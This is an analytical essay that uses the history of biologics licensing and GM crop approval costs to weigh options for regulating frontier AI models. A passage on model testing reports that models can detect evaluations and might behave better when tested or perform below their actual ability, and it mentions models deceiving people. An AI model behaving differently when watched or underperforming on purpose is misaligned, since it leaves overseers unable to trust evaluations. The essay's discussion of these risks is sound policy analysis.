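A law on frontier models could use comparison to save work on routine updates, provided that the regulator chooses each comparator, including the first, only after a full review. Without a full review of the first comparator, the chain of comparisons would start, as it did for many medical devices, with a product accepted only because it was already on the market.

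## Why biologics got their own licensing system

For much of the twentieth century, American officials couldn't measure biologics well enough to rely on comparison, so they licensed the factories and controlled how manufacturers worked. Anyone who wants to supervise frontier developers because their models are hard to test can point to this precedent.

### The deaths of 1901

In 1901 doctors treated diphtheria with an antitoxin from horse blood. The producer injected a horse with increasing doses of diphtheria toxin until its blood could neutralize the toxin, then drew several litres of blood, let it clot and bottled the remaining serum. Technicians measured the serum's strength by injecting guinea pigs with a mixture of serum and toxin.

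The St. Louis health department made its own antitoxin, with a part-time bacteriologist and a janitor. That autumn a horse named Jim developed tetanus a few days after being bled for serum. The department had run out of older serum, so its staff put an earlier date on Jim's and sent it out without the guinea-pig test. Thirteen children died of tetanus, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002).

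People in Camden, New Jersey, were also dying of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. *The Road to the Biotech Revolution* (Bren, 2006) attributes nine children's deaths to contaminated vaccine, while other accounts count eleven deaths. Nearly all the vaccine came from one company, H.K. Mulford. The city's board of health found nothing wrong with the vaccine and thought the infection had entered through the vaccination wounds later, so the cause remained in dispute.

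The scare also did harm. Parents in Chicago began refusing antitoxin for their children, and diphtheria deaths there rose by a third in November.

In 1902, Congress had no general drug-safety statute to adapt, unlike the officials who wrote the biotechnology framework in 1986. As Cook (2022) explains in *Introduction to FDA Review and Approval of Biological Products*, the first general drug law, in 1906, punished companies for adulterated or mislabelled drugs but didn't require approval before sale. Companies didn't have to show that a drug was safe until 1938, or that it worked until 1962.

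### A law that manufacturers wanted

The Biologics Control Act of July 1902 regulated certain kinds of product by licensing the factories that made them. It banned the interstate sale of any "virus, therapeutic serum, toxin, antitoxin, or analogous product" unless it came from a licensed establishment. The label had to show the product's name, the maker's name, address and licence number, and an expiry date. Rules that took effect in August 1903 provided for annual licences and inspections, and required a qualified scientist to supervise production.

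*What Are Biologics?* (Korwek, 2007) quotes a House report on why these products needed more care than ordinary drugs. Doctors could sometimes remove or neutralize a medicine that a patient had swallowed, but an injected antitoxin was "beyond recall". Similarly, a developer generally cannot recall an AI model once people have downloaded it.

The historian Jonathan Liebenau concluded that the large manufacturers were behind the Act, which histories usually present as a response to the children's deaths. The circumstantial evidence for his conclusion is strong. Several cities and states already made their own vaccines or antitoxins, and the companies feared that the scandal would lead more to do so, even though the St. Louis serum had come from a public laboratory. A federal licence would reassure patients and leave production with private companies.

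Senator John Spooner introduced the biologics bill on 4 April, and Congress passed it by the end of June without hearings, floor debate or a recorded vote. The same Senate leaders held up the general food and drug bill, which some industries opposed, until 1906. Weeks after the biologics law passed, the drugmaker Parke-Davis wrote to the Public Health Service, which would administer the law, that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us".

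Strict rules also removed weaker competitors. Inspectors first visited ten plants and recommended licences for six. Two of the others corrected their faults, and several companies closed rather than face inspection. Nobody can say how much the large firms wanted public trust and how much they wanted fewer rivals, and people now ask the same about frontier developers that call for outside testing. In this case, the supporters' self-interest didn't make it a bad law. Bacterial contamination of vaccines fell greatly, and it became unusual for vaccination to leave someone's arm too sore for work.

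### Powers that Congress never spelled out

Because Congress hurried, the Act left out much that officials soon needed. It gave them no clear power to set standards for a product's strength, although a patient given a weak antitoxin could also die. Manufacturers and pharmacists asked for a reference antitoxin so that every company could measure strength in the same units, and the Public Health Service began supplying one in April 1905. The next year it issued its first manufacturing requirement, that companies test every batch of smallpox vaccine for microbes.

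Officials also introduced batch release, under which a manufacturer can't sell a batch until the government has reviewed the company's test results and, often, tested samples itself. The idea came from a wartime fear in 1917 that German spies would contaminate medicines. George McCoy, who ran the government's laboratory, thought the normal checks were enough to deal with spies. He was more concerned about three serums that companies made less well than the Rockefeller Institute, which had developed them. Officials doubted they could order companies to submit every batch, so they asked them to, and the companies agreed.

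A regulation made batch release compulsory for selected products in 1919, and the requirement covered all products by 1932. In 1945 the government's lawyers concluded that the practice had no legal basis, and the next set of regulations left it out. Officials continued the practice anyway, making 1,831 release decisions in 1954. The department's top lawyer overruled the other lawyers in 1960.

Batch release continued in those years because manufacturers cooperated. But when the Public Health Service asked Congress in 1914 for explicit power over standards and production, their trade association objected that officials would learn trade secrets and could refuse licences for medicines that didn't work, though the bill had no provision on effectiveness. The industry eventually relented, but its opposition had delayed the bill by two years, and the Senate never took it up.

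The White House's testing of frontier models also seems to depend on companies cooperating. Such an arrangement can last for decades, as batch release did, but it leaves officials little recourse if a developer refuses.

Licensing also created a problem Congress hadn't foreseen. The Act didn't require a biologic to work, and officials worried that a government licence number would help companies sell useless medicines. When a company applied to license a "serum" of urea and mercury, officials refused on the strained ground that the company had bought the ingredients from somebody else. For years they interpreted the Act narrowly, mainly to avoid licensing quack remedies. A licence for a frontier model could similarly mislead customers who took it as approval for every use.

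Officials sometimes stretched the category too. During the First World War they began supervising arsphenamine, a synthetic arsenic drug for syphilis, and they kept regulating it as a biologic after the war. Cook's list of biological products still includes it because Congress added it to the definition in 1944.

### Why officials controlled the process

A chemist can learn most of what matters about an aspirin tablet by testing it. Aspirin is a single small molecule with a known structure, so the chemist can confirm its identity, measure the dose and look for impurities.

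Horse serum contains many different proteins, and even a modern protein medicine is a mixture, because the cells that produce it attach sugars to the protein in slightly different patterns. Some patterns change how long the medicine lasts in the body or how well it works. Most biologics are also too sensitive to heat for the manufacturer to sterilize the finished product, so the factory has to keep microbes out from the first step.

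BioPharm International's *Protein Therapeutics and the Regulation of Quality* (2007) explains how regulators handled the many new protein medicines that genetic engineering produced in the 1980s. Tests on the finished product revealed little about how it would act in patients. Clinical trials showed this, but only for the batches used in the trial. Regulators therefore required the company to keep using the process that had produced those batches, which people in the industry summed up as "the process is the product".

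Regulators judged a manufacturing process by whether it preserved a result that doctors had already observed in patients, not by whether it looked sensible on its own. A company that changed the process could no longer assume that the trial results applied to its product.

### Live virus in a licensed vaccine

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that the manufacturer was supposed to have killed. After it succeeded in a trial of 1.8 million children, the government licensed several companies to make it. In 1955 vaccinated people began to develop polio. Investigators traced the infections to two batches from Cutter Laboratories in California, in which some virus had survived. The FDA counts more than 260 cases.

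The trial had shown that the vaccine worked when a company made it properly, but it couldn't show that every licensed factory would do so. Cutter had a licence, and officials were reviewing batches at the time, but neither safeguard caught the live virus.

Tests of the finished vaccine can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose that one dose in 1,000 contains live virus and that the laboratory tests 100 doses perfectly. The chance that it finds nothing is

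0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

or about 90 percent. The laboratory would have to test about 3,000 doses to bring that down to 5 percent, and nobody can use a dose after testing it. A batch of 100,000 would meanwhile contain about 100 dangerous ones. It is therefore much better to make sure that the killing step works than to search for survivors afterwards.

On 7 May 1955 the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination while officials inspected every factory and reviewed the safety tests. Bren writes that production resumed under stricter standards and with more precise testing. So officials improved both the process and the tests, even though they already controlled the process closely.

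### How better measurement loosened the rules

By the 1990s laboratories could describe proteins in much more detail, including the sugars attached to them. In 1996 the FDA issued guidance on comparability, which lets a manufacturer change its process if it shows that the products made before and after the change are highly similar and that any differences don't matter to patients. The manufacturer can often show this without another clinical trial. In 1997 Congress replaced the separate licences for the product and the factory with one licence, and told the FDA to minimize the differences between how it reviews biologics and other drugs.

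A few years later, a manufacturing change was associated with serious harm. Patients with kidney failure take a manufactured version of erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells, to treat anaemia. In 2002 researchers described patients who had almost stopped producing red cells and depended on transfusions because their immune systems had reacted against both the medicine and their own hormone. BioPharm International reports that the condition became more frequent after a change to a product sold in Europe. This association doesn't prove that the change was the cause, but the case showed that a protein could pass its laboratory tests and still provoke an immune reaction that the tests were bad at predicting.

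Regulators nevertheless extended comparison to biologics from different companies. A biosimilar is a medicine highly similar to a biologic already on sale, with no clinically meaningful differences in safety, purity or potency. European regulators finalized their first general guideline on biosimilars in 2005, and Congress created an American approval route for them in 2010.

The same American law moved some older medicines into the biologics system. Insulin is a protein, but the FDA had always approved it under ordinary drug law. On 23 March 2020, the approvals for insulin and other proteins became biologics licences. Cook puts the total at 96 approvals. Companies could then apply to sell biosimilar insulin.

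To count as a protein under the rule, and therefore as a biologic, a product must have a defined sequence of more than 40 amino acids. Linked chains are counted together if they are linked that way in nature, so insulin qualifies with chains of 21 and 30. Glucagon, another hormone that controls blood sugar, has 29 and is still regulated as an ordinary drug. The cutoff is arbitrary, much like a compute threshold, but a product that crosses it still faces a full review under the other law.

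By 2025 regulators were willing to drop some of the clinical comparisons too. In a comparative efficacy study, one group of patients takes the original medicine and another takes the biosimilar, and researchers check whether both groups do equally well. Patients vary so much that a trial of several hundred people can miss a small difference between the medicines that a laboratory instrument would detect easily.

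The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026), adopted in March, finds that past efficacy studies generally added nothing pivotal. It explains how a company can do without one. The company lists the properties that affect how the medicine works, ranks them by importance, and measures them in at least ten batches of the original. For each property it usually sets an acceptable range of

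mean ± *x* × standard deviation

where *x* is smaller for more important properties. Suppose the original's potency averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 4, and the company justifies an *x* of 2. Its own batches, usually six or more, should all fall between 92 and 108. A batch at 110 would be outside the range, and the company should have decided beforehand what it would do in that case. The agency also recommends sampling the original over several years, because the original can drift.

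The FDA is moving the same way, though more tentatively. *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025), an FDA draft marked "Not for implementation", addresses when companies need efficacy studies. In March 2026 the agency proposed letting clinical studies use comparison products licensed outside the United States, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that Marty Makary of the FDA expected developers to save hundreds of millions of dollars by avoiding efficacy studies.

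Better measurement has reduced the number of clinical trials, but companies must still study how the body absorbs a biosimilar and consider how the immune system reacts to it. They must also show that they control their manufacturing, which regulators still supervise.

### Whether anyone could measure a frontier model this way

Frontier models are easier to check than vaccines in two respects. A developer can copy a model exactly, so there are no bad batches. The developer can also read every number in the model, whereas a chemist has to work out a protein's structure indirectly.

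The European Medicines Agency bases its approach on the principle that "structure determines function". In a sense this is also true of an AI model, because its weights, together with the prompt and the surrounding software, determine how likely each answer is. But training sets those weights, so researchers can explain only a little of what a large model does by examining them. The agency's conditions for skipping an efficacy study show how much less researchers can infer from a model's structure than from a protein's.

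| Condition | Well-understood protein medicine | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists know how it works | Yes | Only in small part |
| They can measure its structure in detail | Yes, with several methods | Yes, exactly, but they can't predict most behaviour from it |
| Laboratory tests can stand in for its effects in use | Yes, for the main effects | Sometimes, for particular abilities |
| The manufacturer can make it consistently | Yes, within a range | Copies are identical, but a new training run can give a different model |
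| The company fixes its comparison plan in advance | Yes | It could |

The agency won't waive the study for a product whose mechanism nobody understands, and it says many medicines made of living cells wouldn't qualify for a waiver today for reasons like this. A frontier model wouldn't qualify either, and its evaluators have to observe what it does, as doctors do with a drug in a trial.

Those observations can establish a good deal. If a model takes over a simulated company network, it plainly has the ability to do so under those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence, since better tools might change the result. Evaluators can also estimate how often a model misbehaves, but rare behaviour causes the same difficulty as rare contamination. If a model fails badly with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tasks is

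(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 tasks without a bad failure, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day, it could still have up to about 3,000 bad failures daily.

Even this figure holds only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way on both. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a model can often detect signs that it is being tested, which a vaccine can't do. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, in which case 10,000 clean results would reveal little about its behaviour with customers. Tests of ability are somewhat less vulnerable, because a model can't demonstrate a skill that it lacks, but it could still perform below its actual ability.

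### When inspecting the developer is enough

Given these limits, regulators may want to inspect developers instead of testing models, as entity-based regulation could allow. The history of biologics suggests that this works for only some dangers.

Inspectors of modern biologics can rely on the manufacturing process because a clinical trial has shown what the resulting product does to patients. No comparable trial exists for a frontier model's behaviour across all its uses. An inspector might confirm that a developer had filtered its data, followed its training plan and kept perfect records, and still not know whether that plan produces a safe model.

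The inspectors of 1903 had no such trials either, but they knew enough bacteriology to recognize a dangerous stable. They didn't need a theory of how antitoxin worked to see that a horse with tetanus shouldn't supply it. Inspectors could also recognize some dangers at AI companies without a theory of how the models work. Engineers understand how thieves steal files and how an open network connection lets a program reach the internet. In the incidents of 2026, someone who had checked the connections before the exercises might have found the mistake that exposed real companies to attack.

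Inspection is therefore a sound substitute for testing when people understand how a bad practice leads to harm and an inspector can see the practice. Examples include security against theft, the isolation of test environments, control over who can change a model, and whether the company ran the tests it reported. Inspection can't substitute for testing a model's dangerous abilities, because two equally careful developers could train models that differ greatly in how much they help an attacker, and officials would have to test the models to find out. A regulator that relies on inspection also still needs some idea of what could go wrong, which is the difficulty Carpenter raises.

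It is harder to establish by either method whether a model will deceive people or pursue a task recklessly. Tests may not reveal such behavior, and nobody knows a training process that reliably prevents it. Officials would need evidence from both the tests and the training process, along with monitoring after release. Even if all of that evidence is favorable, they should be less confident than a vaccine regulator would be.

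If officials save work by comparing each routine update with a fully reviewed version, the erythropoietin case is a reason to include tests for harms the developer doesn't expect and to keep watching for them after the update.

Licensing frontier models would require skilled inspectors. The Public Health Service had made diphtheria antitoxin in its own laboratory since 1895, so its staff knew what a competent manufacturer should be doing, but few government inspectors have trained a frontier model. The people who could do this work are also the ones a government wants for research. McCoy complained in 1921 that routine batch tests took up a large share of his laboratory's money and kept scientists from other problems. He still hesitated to stop the tests because he remembered how bad some of the serums had been before testing began.

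## What it costs to regulate too much or too little

A government can regulate a new technology too much, blocking useful products while preventing little harm, or too little, allowing a disaster that rules would have prevented. Overregulation is harder to notice because much of the loss consists of products that are never sold. Economists have tried to measure this loss for genetically modified crops.

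### What approval costs a crop developer

In 2011 CropLife International, a federation of the largest crop biotechnology companies, commissioned a survey of what six of them spent to bring one new trait, such as insect resistance, to market. The average was $136 million, according to *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023). This included the cost of getting permission to grow the crop in two countries and import it into at least five.

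The consultancy AgbioInvestor did a similar survey with four companies in 2022, and AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) summarizes the results. AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* directs readers to CropLife, the industry's federation, for copies, so CropLife had a part in both surveys.

| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
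| Total cost of one trait | $136 million | $116 million |
| Cost of regulation | $35 million (26%) | About $44 million (38%) |
| Time from discovery to sale | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |

American prices rose by more than a quarter between the surveys, so the real cost of regulation barely changed. The delay grew much more, and in 2022 regulation took up just over half of the 16.5 years.

Outsiders can't easily check these figures because companies treat their approval costs as trade secrets. Phillips and Williams compared the 2011 survey with 49 estimates by economists, which averaged $7.8 million for one trait in one country. At that average, approval in seven countries would cost about $55 million, which they consider broadly consistent with the industry's $35 million. This comparison gives the industry figure only limited support, because the estimates range from $53,000 to $14.8 million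 and most come from a few teams that may have shared assumptions. Multiplying by seven also probably overstates the total, since a company can submit the same rat study in several countries.

People can also disagree about what counts as a cost of regulation. The industry's figure leaves out early field trials, even though regulators later use the data from them. On the other hand, a careful company would run some of the safety tests even if no law required them. The cost also depends on the type of developer. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* cites two non-profit institutions that expected to spend $1.3 million to $1.5 million developing a blight-resistant potato for poor farmers and getting it approved.

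Delaying a product's approval often costs more than the tests required for it. Phillips and Williams cite a study of several genetically modified crops in which quadrupling the direct cost of approval reduced a crop's net benefit by 1 to 7 percent. A one-year delay reduced the net benefit by 12 percent for an insect-resistant rice and 36 percent for a virus-resistant tomato. Another study found that a two-year delay in approving insect-resistant cotton cost Indian farmers more than $100 million.

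Beghin, This and Jones (2024), in *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes*, combined both kinds of cost in a study that USDA funded. They asked what would happen if a government regulated a gene-edited crop as a GMO instead of as a conventional one. They calculated the crop's present value as

*V* = Σ (*P*ₜ × *B*ₜ − *C*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *B*ₜ is the benefit available in year *t*, *P*ₜ is the proportion of growers who have adopted the crop, and *C*ₜ is that year's cost. The discount rate *r*, set at 4 percent, makes later benefits count for less. Approval as a GMO raises early costs and delays the benefits.

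Experts surveyed for one of their cases estimated that development would take 5 years and cost $10.5 million under conventional rules, compared with 11 years and $20.5 million under GMO rules. Their results imply that the crop would need a potential benefit of about $1.4 million a year to break even under conventional rules, and about $3.4 million under GMO rules. The ratio was similar in their other two cases. But they also assumed that buyers would resist a crop with GMO status, which made its launch slower and more expensive, so the regulator isn't responsible for the whole difference.

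### Which crops never reached farmers

A fixed cost matters most to products with small markets. Phillips and Williams suppose that a company earns $10 a year from each hectare planted with its modified crop trait. The low end of one range they give for approving a crop's first modified trait in a developing country is $500,000. Farmers would have to plant 5,000 hectares a year for ten years for the company to recover that amount, even ignoring interest. Phillips and Williams count at least 40 maize-growing countries where that is unlikely.

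The National Academies' *Genetically Modified Pest-Protected Plants* (2000) warned that high testing costs could create "orphan" crops that nobody finds worthwhile to improve. Approvals fit that warning. According to *USDA's revised biotechnology regulation's contribution to increasing agricultural sustainability*, 109 of the 136 petitions USDA had granted were for seven major crops.

CAST's *Regulatory Barriers to the Development of Innovative Agricultural Biotechnology* (2018), by a group of mostly university plant scientists, makes the strongest claim about lost crops. Public institutions and small companies had produced almost a thousand genetically modified "events" in crops with small markets. Yet only two crops from public institutions had gone on sale, a papaya and a flax that was sold only briefly. CAST mainly blames regulation for how few reached the market.

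An event is a single insertion of DNA into a plant, and developers discard most events whatever the law requires. In the 2011 survey, companies produced an average of about 1,300 events for each trait they eventually sold. CAST also mentions a virus-resistant plum that passed American review but had not reached the market, so approval wasn't the only obstacle. Several members of the group had developed modified crops, so they knew the problem but also had a stake in how it was solved. Their best evidence is a rice with a gene for blight resistance. Breeders could freely use the conventionally crossed version, but developers shelved the engineered version, which had the same gene, because it needed expensive approvals.

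Argentina offers a rough test of the effects of lighter rules. Since 2015 it has treated many gene-edited organisms as conventional if they contain no foreign DNA. Whelan, Gutti and Lema (2020), in *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics*, compared the developers of these products with the developers of approved GMOs. *Evolution of the Canadian regulatory system for plant biotechnology* reports their finding that multinational companies accounted for 90 percent of the GMOs but 9 percent of the newer products, while local companies and public research institutes accounted for 8 percent of the GMOs and 59 percent of the newer products.

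The technology changed along with the rule, since gene editing is cheaper and easier than older methods. Many of the newer products were also unfinished projects. The campaign group GMWatch quotes Jan Plagge, head of a European organic farmers' association, as arguing that patents keep small firms out of gene editing more than regulation does. The Argentine figures don't support him very well, since small developers did take part once approval became cheap. But a developer who gets a favourable ruling still doesn't know what they will later pay for a patent licence.

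Canada's trait-based rule doesn't remove the problem. *Regulatory Barriers to Innovative Plant Breeding in Canada* finds that many public breeders avoid novel traits altogether. They would have to keep the novel plants separate from their other varieties, and most can't afford to run two breeding programmes.

### What frontier AI laws might cost

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI developers in the same way, and the oldest state frontier AI law is little more than a year old. Until developers publish what they spend, researchers can make only rough estimates.

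To use invented figures, a developer might need ten employees, at $400,000 each, to write its safety framework and handle incident reports, plus an auditor for $1 million. The total of $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 0.025 percent for one with $20 billion. It would take all the revenue of a startup that brings in $5 million, which is why these laws exempt small companies from their strictest duties.

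The crop studies suggest that officials should also count the cost of delay. A developer can work on a safety framework while it trains a model, but it can't sell a model while regulators are still deciding whether to allow it.

### When failure costs people their trust

Too little regulation can hurt people who never use the faulty product. After the St. Louis deaths, parents in Chicago refused antitoxin, and diphtheria deaths there rose by a third in November 1901. The refusals may not explain the whole increase, because one month's figures for an infectious disease can change for many reasons. But parents couldn't tell good serum from bad, so it made sense for them to distrust both.

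Hospital managers could respond to an AI disaster elsewhere by suspending a tumour detector that was not involved. If the detector finds 30 cancers a year that doctors would have missed, a two-year suspension would delay treatment for 60 patients. A careful developer therefore has a reason to want minimum standards for its rivals.

Disasters also tend to produce hurried laws, such as the 1902 act on biologics. A government that waits for an accident before regulating may end up with worse regulation than if it had started earlier.

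### Models that nobody can recall

How bad a mistake is depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can repair it, limit who uses it or switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download the model, run it and build on it. The developer cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

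Suppose a flaw causes $1 million of harm a day and the developer discovers it after ten days. Withdrawing a hosted model would limit the harm to $10 million. If the weights were public and people used them for two years, the harm could reach about $730 million.

A developer can host a model first and release its weights later. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For those 12 days, Moonshot could still have changed its mind. A law could require a longer hosted period before any release of weights, so that outside testers could find problems while the developer could still correct them. But this would delay users who need to run the model themselves, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to another company.

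Some harms are permanent even when a developer hosts the model and can shut it off. If the model helps a thief steal medical records, shutting it off won't make the records secret again. Excessive regulation can also do permanent damage, since a startup that closes while waiting for approval probably won't reopen if Congress later repeals the law.

### A lead of three months

Open models also limit what a rule can achieve if it covers only some developers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier a public closed model had first matched the best open model's score on a broad index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

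The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model, which is one reason estimates differ. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, so open models may be further behind than they appear on public ones. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

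If American law kept a dangerous ability off the market, a foreign developer outside its reach might release the same ability for free about three months later. Defenders would have to act quickly to make use of that delay. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, from China's Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

The gap matters much less for duties about a developer's own conduct. A company that has to isolate its test environments will cause fewer accidents regardless of what Moonshot publishes. The gap also means that delay hurts the companies a rule does cover, since a 30-day review before release would use up about a third of a 93-day lead.

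### When a duty is worth its cost

A simple rule puts the two kinds of mistake on the same scale. A duty pays for itself when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *c*

where *p* is the yearly probability of a disaster, *H* is the harm it would do, *s* is the share of that harm the duty would prevent, and *c* is what the duty costs each year.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a disaster would do $200 billion of harm and has a 0.5 percent chance of happening in any year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so a duty that prevents 20 percent of it is worth $200 million a year. If ten developers each pay $5 million a year to comply, the duty costs $50 million, well below what it is worth. If the probability is only 0.1 percent, the same duty is worth $40 million a year and costs more than it saves.

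| Yearly probability | Share of harm prevented | Yearly benefit | Worth $50 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | $200 million | Yes |
| 0.125% | 20% | $50 million | Breaks even |
| 0.1% | 20% | $40 million | No |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | $25 million | No |

The last row shows that a restriction may not be worth its cost if the lead over open models is short. In this example, the restriction would prevent 20 percent of the harm if it lasted for the two years that defenders need to prepare, but open models catch up after three months. If the risk is spread evenly over the two years, the restriction prevents only 2.5 percent of the harm.

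The cost in the formula should include delays and abandoned products as well as salaries and audits. The benefit should include treatments that people accept but would have refused if a disaster had happened.

Nobody knows the yearly probability of a disaster, and nobody can learn it from experience in time. The 3/*n* limit on testing models for rare failures applies here too, with *n* counting years instead of tasks. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below the break-even figure of 0.125 percent would take about 2,400 years without a disaster, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

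Guesses about the other numbers add to the error. If the true probability, harm and share prevented could each be anywhere from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, the $200 million benefit could be anywhere from about $7 million to $5.4 billion. With a range that wide, an advocate on either side could get the answer they wanted using defensible numbers.

The rule is more useful in reverse, with officials working out the break-even probability and asking whether it is believable. A duty that cost $5 million a year instead of $50 million would break even at a probability of 0.0125 percent, or one disaster in 8,000 years. Anyone who opposed it because of its cost would have to be very confident that frontier models are safe. A duty that cost $5 billion a year would break even at 12.5 percent, a probability few people would accept without strong evidence. The method doesn't work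 for a harm that nobody can price, such as human extinction.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can change the course of a new technology fairly cheaply but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of poor foresight, he cited a British royal commission from the early days of the car, which thought the worst problem would be dust from untarred roads.

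Collingridge recommended choosing options that people could correct later and limiting the harm from mistakes, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve this problem. A developer can follow this advice by releasing a model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Lawmakers can follow it by giving rules expiry dates and scheduled reviews, since rules, like technologies, become harder to change as companies build their businesses around them. USDA took 33 years to thoroughly revise its plant-pest rules, and a court then struck down the revision.

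A law with an expiry date ends unless the legislature renews it. This puts the burden of proof on the law's supporters and removes laws that nobody wants to defend. But a good law can also lapse because legislators are deadlocked, and companies may put off expensive safety work if they expect the requirement to expire in a year.

With a scheduled review, the rule stays in force while officials examine it. They must publish their findings by a fixed date, and the legislature or agency then decides whether to change the rule. This keeps useful rules from lapsing because of deadlock, but a review is easier to ignore. Officials also need data for a review to achieve much, so a frontier law could require developers to report what they spend on compliance and how long each release waits for approval. Crop regulators never had such figures and still depend largely on the industry's surveys.

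Whether a rule should expire or stay in force if the legislature does nothing depends on which mistake would be worse. A compulsory pause on hosted models should probably expire, because it is costly and officials could impose it again. A rule about publishing the weights of the most dangerous models should stay in force during a review, because even a short gap would let a developer release weights that nobody could take back.
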